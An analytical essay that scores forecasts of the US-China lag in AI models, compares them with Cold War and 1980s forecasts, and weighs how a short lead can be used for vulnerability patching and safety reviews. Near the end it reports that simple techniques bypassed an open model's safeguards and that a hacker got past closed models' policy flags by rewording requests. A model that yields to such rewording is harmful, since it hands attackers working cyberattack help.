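DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 made it usual to measure the US lead over China in months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that DeepSeek had produced a model close in performance to American models seven to ten months older.

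Lee told Reuters in March that China had been six to nine months behind in everything but was now probably "three months behind in some of the core technologies" and ahead in a few areas (The News International, *China's AI gap with US shrinks to three months*). Both that headline and The Kathmandu Post's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to three months* (2025) omit the qualifier "in some of the core technologies". Lee's earlier figure of six to nine months fits Epoch AI's seven-month average. His three-month figure is at least a month too short for models overall, though it could be right for the technologies he had in mind.

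In May 2025 Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, gave the same range in June, and Bessent gave it again in April 2026. The range may have been right each time, but both countries released many new models in the ten months between the two officials' statements, so the unchanged figure may be a talking point rather than a new measurement.

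The Sacks figure comes from *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check that also collects several other estimates. In September 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said China was "nanoseconds" behind, clearly meaning almost level. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it was six months behind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimated that a Chinese company matches the best new American model in roughly six to 18 months. This is the forward-looking lag, so it does not contradict Hassabis's figure.

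President Trump said three times between 13 and 21 January 2026 that America was leading China "by a lot" or "by a tremendous amount". PolitiFact rated the claim Half True, because America had a large advantage in chips but only a few months' lead in models. The rating seems fair, but mainly because Trump gave no figure and didn't say how he was measuring the lead. On Epoch AI's figures, America had about seven times as much AI compute as China, which is a lot, but its lead in models was probably around half a year.

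Chinese developers were often more modest about their progress than American commentators were. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI (Z.ai) warned in January 2026 that the gap might be widening. McGuire notes in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that when DeepSeek released V4 in April, its technical paper compared the model's reasoning and agentic abilities to those of American models about six months old. That gap is closer to CAISI's estimate of eight months than to the two months implied by DeepSeek's own benchmark scores.

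Claims of parity returned with Kimi K3 in July. Two days after its announcement, Ryan Fedasiuk wrote that the usual lag of six to eight months had shrunk to nearly "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). That was true on the Artificial Analysis index, but Epoch AI's index, the measure used here, put K3 four to five months behind. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. A fall of six places can't be converted into months, but it shows how quickly the ranking goes out of date.

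### Forecasts with a date attached

Few people have forecast the lag in a form that others can score. One such forecast is in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It has the leading Chinese company about six months behind the leading American one in mid-2026. CAISI put GLM-5.2, from June 2026, six months behind the American frontier, and K3 was four to six months behind on Epoch AI's index in July. The scenario was about right more than a year ahead. Assuming that the lag of early 2025 would not change much would have given the same answer, and that is still a better method than most speakers used.

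Prediction markets such as Polymarket let people bet on which company will have the top-ranked model on the Arena at a given date. These bets have a fixed source and a deadline, which leave little room for dispute, but they don't measure the size of the lead. A market would resolve the same way whether a Chinese company was one month behind or two years behind.

In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that one speaker at the same event thought even that might be highly optimistic. The three-year deadline is January 2029. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score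 is better. At 20%, Lin would score 0.04 if no Chinese company gets ahead and 0.64 if one does. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

One result can't show whether a forecast of 20% was right, because an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five. Testing a person's probabilities requires many of their forecasts, and hardly anyone who talks about the US-China lead has made many.

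Recorded Future also forecasts that China is unlikely to "sustainably surpass" America by 2030, but nobody can score that forecast until "sustainably" is defined. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 are even harder to score because they depend on which policies America adopts. Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, criticises the assumptions in Anthropic's essay, beginning with the one that AI will transform the world within two years.

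### When China will match Mythos Preview

The most precise forecast still outstanding is in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, from July 2026. It gives dates on which Chinese models should reach 161 on Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview's estimated score.

| Trend used | Central date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese frontier models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |
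| Moonshot alone | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai alone | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |

As of 5 December 2026 this apparently has not happened, but it is too early to count that against the forecast. The range of forecast dates for Chinese models as a whole has not begun. The ranges for Moonshot and Z.ai have, but their central dates are weeks away. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American model only 93 days older, but that was on a different index and doesn't settle the question.

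The ranges are too narrow because they treat Mythos Preview's score of 161 as exact, when its 90% range is 158 to 166. K3 scored 155.5 in July, so reaching 161 on 7 March implies a gain of about 8.5 points a year. At that pace, the forecast date would be the end of October 2026 for a target of 158 and October 2027 for a target of 166. To score the forecast fairly, an analyst should keep the target at 161 even if a better estimate for Mythos Preview appears later, and note separately how much the new estimate would have changed the result.

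### The scores

| Date | Who | Claim | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Schmidt | Possibly level in five years | US ahead in November 2022 | Wrong for language models |
| 2018 | Lee | China slightly ahead in five years | US ahead in 2023 | Wrong for language models |
| March 2021 | US commission | China could lead within a decade if trends hold | Trends changed in 2022 | Cannot be scored |
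| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least two or three years behind | No more than 14 months | At least 10 months too long |
| April 2024 | Tsai | Possibly two years behind | About 13 months | About 11 months too long |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | About two years behind | No more than 14 months | At least 10 months too long |
| Late 2024 | Schmidt | Level or very close | At least 4 months | Too short |
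| January 2025 | Amodei | 7 to 10 months | Between 4 and 14 months | Plausible |
| March 2025 | Lee | 3 months in some core technologies | At least 4 months overall | Slightly short |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | About 6 months in mid-2026 | 4 to 6 months | About right |
| June 2025 | Sacks | 3 to 6 months | At least 4 months | Plausible |
| September 2025 | Huang | "Nanoseconds" | At least 4 months | Too short |
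| January 2026 | Hassabis | 6 months | About 4 to 6 months for open models | About right |
| January 2026 | Trump | "By a lot" | Months in models, sevenfold in compute | No number to score |
| April 2026 | Bessent | 3 to 6 months | 5 or 8 months, depending on near-ties | Right on one calculation |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | About half a year | 8 months | Slightly short |
| July 2026 | Fedasiuk | "A matter of weeks" | 4 to 5 months | Too short |
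| July 2026 | scaling01 | Mythos Preview matched around March 2027 | Not due | Pending |

These are statements that attracted attention, and extreme claims attract more of it. A random sample of expert opinion would probably look better.

### Reacting to the latest model

The direction of the errors matched the news at the time. The three estimates that were too long by ten months or more all date from the period between ChatGPT and the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4. Schmidt's late-2024 estimate and Fedasiuk's, which were too short, came days or weeks after an impressive Chinese release, and Lee's came two months after R1. Ding said in 2023 that people overestimate China every time a new Chinese model comes out. He and his co-authors then made the opposite error and overestimated the US lead.

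Part of the error comes from timing, because someone who checks the lag only when a new Chinese model is in the news will see only its low points. Timing can't explain all of the error, because even at its low points between 2023 and 2025 the lag was about four months.

Declarations of parity have so far come early. Schmidt and Fedasiuk each made one, and Stanford HAI's brief *Beyond DeepSeek* states that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead" in capabilities and adoption. That may be true of adoption and of open-weight models, where Chinese companies are very strong. But none of these declarations marked the start of a period when the best Chinese model matched the best American one on a broad index. Chinese models have reached parity in single skills, as K3 did in making web pages. The next declaration may be right, so each still needs checking, preferably a month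 or two after the model's release.

### How steady the lag has been

Two news reports in July 2026 described a sharp fall in the American lead. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts put the lead at three years or more after the chip controls of 2022, and says it then shrank to months and, seemingly, to weeks. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) says China went from up to five years behind to a few months behind. Both reports describe the change in opinion more accurately than the change in the models.

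Chinese laboratories took 18 to 24 months to match GPT-3, 14 months to match GPT-4 and about eight months to match GPT-5. The lag has shortened since 2020, but mostly before the middle of 2024. Since then, estimates from CAISI or based on Epoch AI's index have mostly been between four and eight months. If scaling01's central forecast is right, matching Mythos Preview will take eleven months, which would be the first clear increase in this short series.

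A useful test of any forecaster is whether they beat a simple rule. Someone who always answered "seven months" would have been off by six or seven months in the spring of 2024, when Tsai and Schmidt were off by ten or eleven. That comparison gives the rule the benefit of hindsight, because seven months is an average that Epoch AI did not publish until January 2026. But the rule would also have been within about three months of every estimate for 2026 from CAISI or on Epoch AI's index, which is a fair test. Anyone who claims that the lead has vanished or grown to years should have evidence strong enough to justify departing from the rule.

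### Speakers' interests

Some errors match the speaker's interests. Huang wants to sell more chips in China, and the case for restricting exports is weaker if China is already nearly level. Lee runs a Chinese AI company, 01.AI, and both of his claims that can be scored were too optimistic about China. Tsai overestimated China's lag in the same interview in which he blamed American chip controls for damaging Alibaba's cloud business.

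The 2021 commission recommended tens of billions of dollars in federal spending on AI research. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) points out that its 15 members included people from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Asked about bias, the Microsoft member said that the commission had also consulted academics and civil society groups, and that he had abstained from some recommendations to avoid a conflict of interest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a longer history of companies citing China when they wanted lighter rules or more defence contracts, including Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony.

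However, an interest that fits an error is easy to find once the error is known. An American AI company can use a short lead to argue for subsidies and a long one to impress investors. Toner, Xiao and Ding were arguing for regulation, which is safer if the lead is long, but they were also reporting what Chinese researchers had told them. Amodei and Sacks both gave plausible figures, though Amodei wants strict chip controls and competes with DeepSeek, and Sacks was warning that overly strict controls could backfire. Trump's claim that the lead was tremendous was too vague to test. He made it on the day his administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, which a large lead would make less risky.

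Schmidt is the best test case because he has made the most claims. Fortune (2020) noted that he had invested in AI start-ups and had a huge holding in Alphabet, and suggested that he was stoking fears about China. His investments could explain his warnings in 2017, 2021 and late 2024, but not why he said in the spring of 2024, when he presumably had much the same investments, that America was years ahead.

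## Earlier forecasts of a national lead: the atomic bomb, the missile gap and Japan's Fifth Generation project

Much of the evidence about the AI race is still secret, including how companies train their models and which models they have not released. Forecasts from three older contests can now be checked, because the secrets have come out or the deadline has passed. American officials overestimated their lead in atomic weapons after 1945, and around 1960 they feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. In the early 1980s, some American experts warned that Japan was about to take the lead in AI, which it never did.

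### When the Soviet Union would have the bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and only the Soviet Union seemed likely to follow soon. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project that built the bomb, gave Congress and the War Department several estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build one. Physicists who had worked on the project, including Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, also gave estimates. The earliest estimate below is from the Franck Report, a memorandum by scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2011). The historian Gordin collects most of the others in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

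| Date of estimate | Source | Expected date of a Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Franck Report | 1948 or 1949 | A year too early at most |
| September 1945 | Groves | 1952 to 1955 | 3 to 6 years too late |
| October 1945 | Szilard | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | About 1951 | About 2 years too late |
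| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1953 | About 4 years too late |

Groves knew more about the bomb than anyone else in the table, but his estimates were the least accurate. He had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, and he knew that a trust under his control held 97% of the world's known uranium. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally expected the Soviet bomb later.

The last row comes from the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman. It gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest that was even "remotely possible". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about a year after the memorandum. An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust from the test on 3 September 1949, but the news had not reached the CIA's analysts when the agency repeated its 1953 estimate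 on 20 September, three weeks after the test. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

After the Soviet atomic test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date the CIA had considered possible, but not of the date it had considered most probable, which a senator read aloud in response. The hearing is included in Burr's (2009) collection of declassified documents on the test. A forecaster who gives two dates should say beforehand which one to score.

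### Why the estimates were wrong

According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the agency's analysts treated pre-war geological surveys as a firm limit on Soviet uranium, despite good evidence against this. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month, roughly a hundred times the American rate of production. That was enough to extract up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month from ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much calcium. The analysts decided that the known reserves could not support a project of that size, so it must be going badly. They did not know that Soviet miners were digging lower-grade ore in the Urals.

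Judging Chinese models by China's chip supply can lead to the same mistake, because the chip shortage can suggest a longer lag than tests of the models show. When the two disagree, there is more reason to doubt the estimate based on supply than the test results.

The analysts also based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American project. Steury points out that this left out Soviet espionage, technical information the Americans had published, German scientists working for the Soviet Union, and the advantage of knowing that a bomb could be made. Until at least 1950, the CIA did not believe that spying on the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviet Union.

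Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951, about when Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected it. Espionage can therefore explain most of the physicists' error but at most about half of the CIA's. Gordin thinks Groves was right that industry would be a greater obstacle than physics, but failed to allow for Stalin's ability to put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population. The main error was to ignore the Soviet Union's shortcuts and how hard it was willing to try.

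The error went unnoticed for years because the forecasts were vaguely worded. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device or building up a stockpile. Gordin found people who said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Sacks and Bessent's "three to six months" may also have been repeated unchanged as time passed.

AI companies have shortcuts too, including distillation, published research and the knowledge that something works. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model could learn to reason in steps. But Chinese companies publish their best models, often with the parameters, whereas the Soviet Union hid its test. Outsiders can test these models within days, so they are very unlikely to misjudge a released model by four years. Estimates of when a follower will release its next model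 are more likely to be wrong in the way the forecasts of the 1940s were, because they depend on training methods and chip supplies that outsiders cannot see.

### What the atomic monopoly obtained

The American monopoly lasted 49 months, which is 8 to 16 times as long as the AI lead that Bessent claimed. At the start, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which surrendered within days. The monopoly gave the United States much less leverage over the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Gordin writes that control of the world's known uranium significantly slowed the Soviet project but did not stop it.

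American planners were unsure what an atomic attack would achieve. The *Harmon Report*, a secret military study from May 1949, expected bombing to make Soviet commanders limit, postpone or abandon some of their campaigns, but could not predict which. It also warned of retaliation and of psychological effects that would harm Allied war aims, but still counted the bomb as a major part of Allied strength.

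The American monopoly on the bomb may have restrained Stalin. Burr writes that having his own bomb emboldened him to support North Korea's plan to invade the South, and the invasion began in June 1950. The Communist victory in China in October 1949 had also strengthened his side, so it is hard to say how much the bomb contributed to his decision.

America stayed ahead after its monopoly ended. The Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. By then, some estimators had gone from underestimating Soviet capability to overestimating it. Within six weeks of the Soviet test, US Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States.

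### Five hundred missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) forecast that the Soviet Union would have ten missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and 500 within another two or three years. At the time, the United States planned to build 65 by 1961.

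The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier forecast about bombers, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In 1956 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have about 500 long-range bombers, partly because it would need that many to destroy its presumed targets. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers on photographed planes and found that the factory was making bombers in batches of five, rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed, so the forecast no longer held. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence kept the figure of 500 but applied it to ICBMs instead.

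The next year's estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, again gave 500 missiles by 1961 or 1962. According to its footnotes, the agencies had "selected arbitrarily" the numbers of missiles to give some measure of what Soviet industry could produce. The numbers did not represent what the Soviet Union was likely to want or have. The agencies also said they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs.

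In February 1960 the agencies approved a more careful forecast. It counted launchers, because a missile without one is of little immediate use. Bird and Bird's collection lists the forecast alongside the actual numbers.

| Date | Main forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual Soviet launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
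| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

The main forecast of Soviet missile numbers for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, although it was made only about 16 months earlier. The Soviet Union had a working missile, but it was huge and needed fuel that crews could not store in it for long. Soviet leaders deployed a few and waited for a better design.

There were signs of this at the time. By August 1959 the Soviet Union had carried out 25 ICBM tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of American experts had expected, and nobody had found an operational launch site. In the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, an August 1960 estimate, the agencies acknowledged that they had reasoned partly from Soviet strategy because they lacked direct evidence. They could not agree on how many launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963, and offered 200,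 400 and 700 as possible totals. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the lack of evidence was itself informative, and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Even the lowest total, which the Army and Navy preferred, was more than twice the true one.

Analysts who predicted a missile gap wrongly inferred Soviet capability from intent. They assumed that the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to destroy America's bombers on the ground, worked out how many that would take, and treated Soviet factories' ability to build them as a sign that the factories were building them.

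Each service's estimates also matched its interests. The Air Force wanted more missiles of its own and gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest and most accurate ones. CIA and Air Force analysts distrusted the low figures partly because of this rivalry, and that distrust made their own estimates less accurate.

### The 1960 election and the satellite photographs

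John F. Kennedy warned of a missile gap in at least nine speeches during his 1960 presidential campaign, according to *Where the Missile Gap Went*. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* explains that the charge suited his argument that the country had stagnated under President Eisenhower. He blamed "complacent miscalculations" and budget cuts, among other failings.

Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. He had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and he had seen photographs from the U-2, a secret spy plane. But he would not reveal the U-2 to Congress, so he could not explain his confidence. Senator Stuart Symington, one of his main critics, had heard from an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas missile, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. The CIA investigated and found nothing to support the claim.

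Kennedy seems to have believed the claim of a missile gap, which came up in an intelligence briefing he received as a candidate, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. He won very narrowly, but that doesn't show that the issue decided the result. Within weeks of his taking office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave a briefing, and newspapers reported that the gap had disappeared. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported that the White House called the stories "absolutely wrong" and Republicans called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign".

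To settle the question, the agencies had to show that missiles were absent from a very large country. U-2 planes had photographed only part of it, and the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful Corona satellite mission returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were a bluff.

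By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where launch sites were most likely. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The document also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The agencies could forecast nearly two years ahead quite well once they started from launchers they had seen.

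The United States was ahead throughout the supposed missile gap. Its first ICBM became operational in September 1959, and it never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union in that period, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

Analysts can assess a rival's released AI models better than the agencies could assess Soviet missiles in 1961, because they can run the models themselves. If a developer exaggerates its scores, as Khrushchev exaggerated his missiles, independent tests will probably expose it. Smuggled chips and unreleased models are harder to assess, as Soviet missiles were in 1960. Photographs can help to count data centres, but they can't show what a company is training inside. The argument that China must have a secret model because it badly wants to win relies on the same reasoning as the estimate of 500 Soviet missiles.

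### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a fifth generation of computers. Earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors and successively denser chips. The fifth was to reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and pictures, and converse in ordinary language. Its designers planned to run many processors at once and program them in formal logic. They aimed for at least 100 million logical inferences a second, a thousand or more times the speed of existing machines.

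The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck brought the project to a wide American audience in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They warned that Japan could take the lead in AI and, through it, in the whole computer industry. They thought even partial success could be very valuable, and called for a national centre to organise an American response. Their warning was plausible because Japanese companies had just overtaken American ones in memory chips. Feigenbaum also had a commercial interest, because he had co-founded companies that sold expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

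American companies and the US government both responded. Computer and chip companies set up a joint research company, MCC, in Texas. In 1983 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars over the next decade. In 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research.

By 1992 the Japanese project had spent more than $400 million. It had trained many researchers and built working parallel computers with hundreds of processors, along with an operating system and a programming language for them. Its planners had hoped for machines that could converse and understand pictures, but the project had not produced them, and computer companies showed little interest in its designs. Ordinary computers had become so much faster and cheaper that specialised logic machines were hard to justify. The ministry eventually offered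 the software free to anyone.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that AI would become economically important, but they wrongly expected progress to come from encoding human knowledge as rules and reasoning over them quickly. Today's leading models instead use neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, an approach with few supporters when the project began. Much of the American response took the same rule-based approach as Japan, so someone who accurately measured a lead in expert systems in 1985 would have learned almost nothing about who would lead in AI later.

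The forecast also used a government's plan as evidence of what it would achieve, much as the headline about Schmidt's 2017 speech used China's AI strategy. Neither Japan's plan nor China's came with a product anyone could test.

The Fifth Generation project is therefore a poor guide to the current gap between released models, which analysts can measure, but a useful warning about long forecasts. American and Chinese companies now train similar models by similar methods, so the time one takes to match the other is a useful measure of the gap. If a different method replaced the current one, a six-month lead in the old one might be worth very little. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was a much smaller change, yet trends fitted to earlier models still underestimated the progress that followed.

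## Comparing a lead with the time its uses take

Judging whether a lead of a few months is useful takes four steps:

1. Name one use and decide when it counts as finished. Repairing a software flaw, for example, is finished when users have installed the fix, not when a programmer has written it.
2. Estimate how long that takes, from records of similar work if possible, and add any delay before the work starts.
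3. Find the lag in the skill that the use depends on, and take the low end of the range.
4. Compare the two times.

The low end is safer because overestimating the time does more harm than underestimating it. If a bank expects criminals to take seven months to get a new hacking tool and they take four, it may face attacks with its repairs half done. If it expects the tool too early, it hurries unnecessarily.

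### Repairing software before attackers have the same tools

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who have the best closed models can use that time to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in cyber abilities, so by the rule above a defender should plan for four months.

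Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, was an attempt to use this window. The first named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Within a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

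Flaws took much longer to fix in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects. For each flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm had to reproduce the problem, reassess how serious it was, check that nobody had already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer then had to write a patch. The table shows the progress made on the serious flaws by 22 May.

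| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found and rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch, though many of the reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed unannounced patches. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

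The queue then grew. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the models had found over 29,000 possible flaws and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them in six months. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if the models found nothing more.

Anthropic responded by letting maintainers sign up for scans and check the findings themselves, which shifts the work to maintainers rather than removing it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had received 45 reports and assessed 34 by early November. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were minor.

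Counts of the fixes differ. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 fixes in early November, only 15 more than two months before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later figure of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which makes the result look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Maintainers had fixed 4% of the roughly 5,000 reported flaws by the lower count and 12% by the higher one, and even 12% is a small share after seven months.

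Companies that fix their own code don't have to wait for volunteers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. But users still have to install the patches. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the ratings company Moody's.

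### When the window closed

In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would make cyber threats dramatically worse within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations.

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that it trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. The weights therefore came out around 28 August, 143 days (4.7 months) after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

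The Anthropic post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) treated this as the end of the head start. In its tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reported that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

Broader tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it scored on Epoch AI's cyber index where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. That earlier point was before the announcement of Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security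 firm Irregular, though this was the firm's best result for an open model. Defenders should probably still count the window as closed in late August, because a skilled attacker needs help with the hard steps more than a model that can do everything alone.

Planning for four months would have worked, but planning for the lag of 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025 would have failed, even at the low end. Relying on a forecast of general ability would have been worse, because scaling01 expected Chinese models to take about eleven months to match Mythos Preview overall.

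Two weeks to write a patch and three months to get it installed add up to about three and a half months. The original partners could fit that into 143 days if they started at once. The organisations that joined on 2 June had only 87 days left, so for many of them the window was already too short. **The window sufficed for large companies that started early and control their own updates, but not for most open-source software.**

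So far, the damage has been smaller than the number of unfixed flaws might suggest. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 as of 6 October. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is good evidence against the most alarming predictions, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and five or six weeks is a short period to judge from.

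Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on defence. Uren describes a hacker of doubtful skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed American models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies, and the hacker got around those by rewording the requests. Uren is right that restrictions don't last, but a delay can still be worth having if defenders use it, as Mozilla did.

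The next window may have to be used faster. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), maintainers will get 30 days instead of 90 before the company publishes a serious flaw, starting in January 2027. Anthropic reasons that other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it secret for months no longer protects anyone. Flaws in critical infrastructure can take longer than 30 days to repair, and for those Anthropic will agree on a timetable with the vendor.

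### Spending part of a lead on caution

Anthropic argues in its essay on competition with China that a close race puts pressure on companies to release models before testing them properly, and leads governments to avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. On this view, one of the best uses of a lead is to spend some of it on safety work.

The usual objection is that a lead of a few months is too short to use. The Pentagon took a similar position in its January 2026 AI strategy, declaring that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly.

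How much a review costs depends on how much development stops while it runs:

Lead spent = length of the review × share of development that stops

If all development stops for a 30-day review, the review uses a third of a three-month lead or an eighth of an eight-month lead. If the review occupies only a tenth of the developer's staff and chips, it uses three days of the lead. If the developer carries on training its next model as usual, the review delays the release but does not reduce the lead in capability. Stopping all development for 30 days before each of four releases a year would use four months of lead, more than a country with a three-month lead has.

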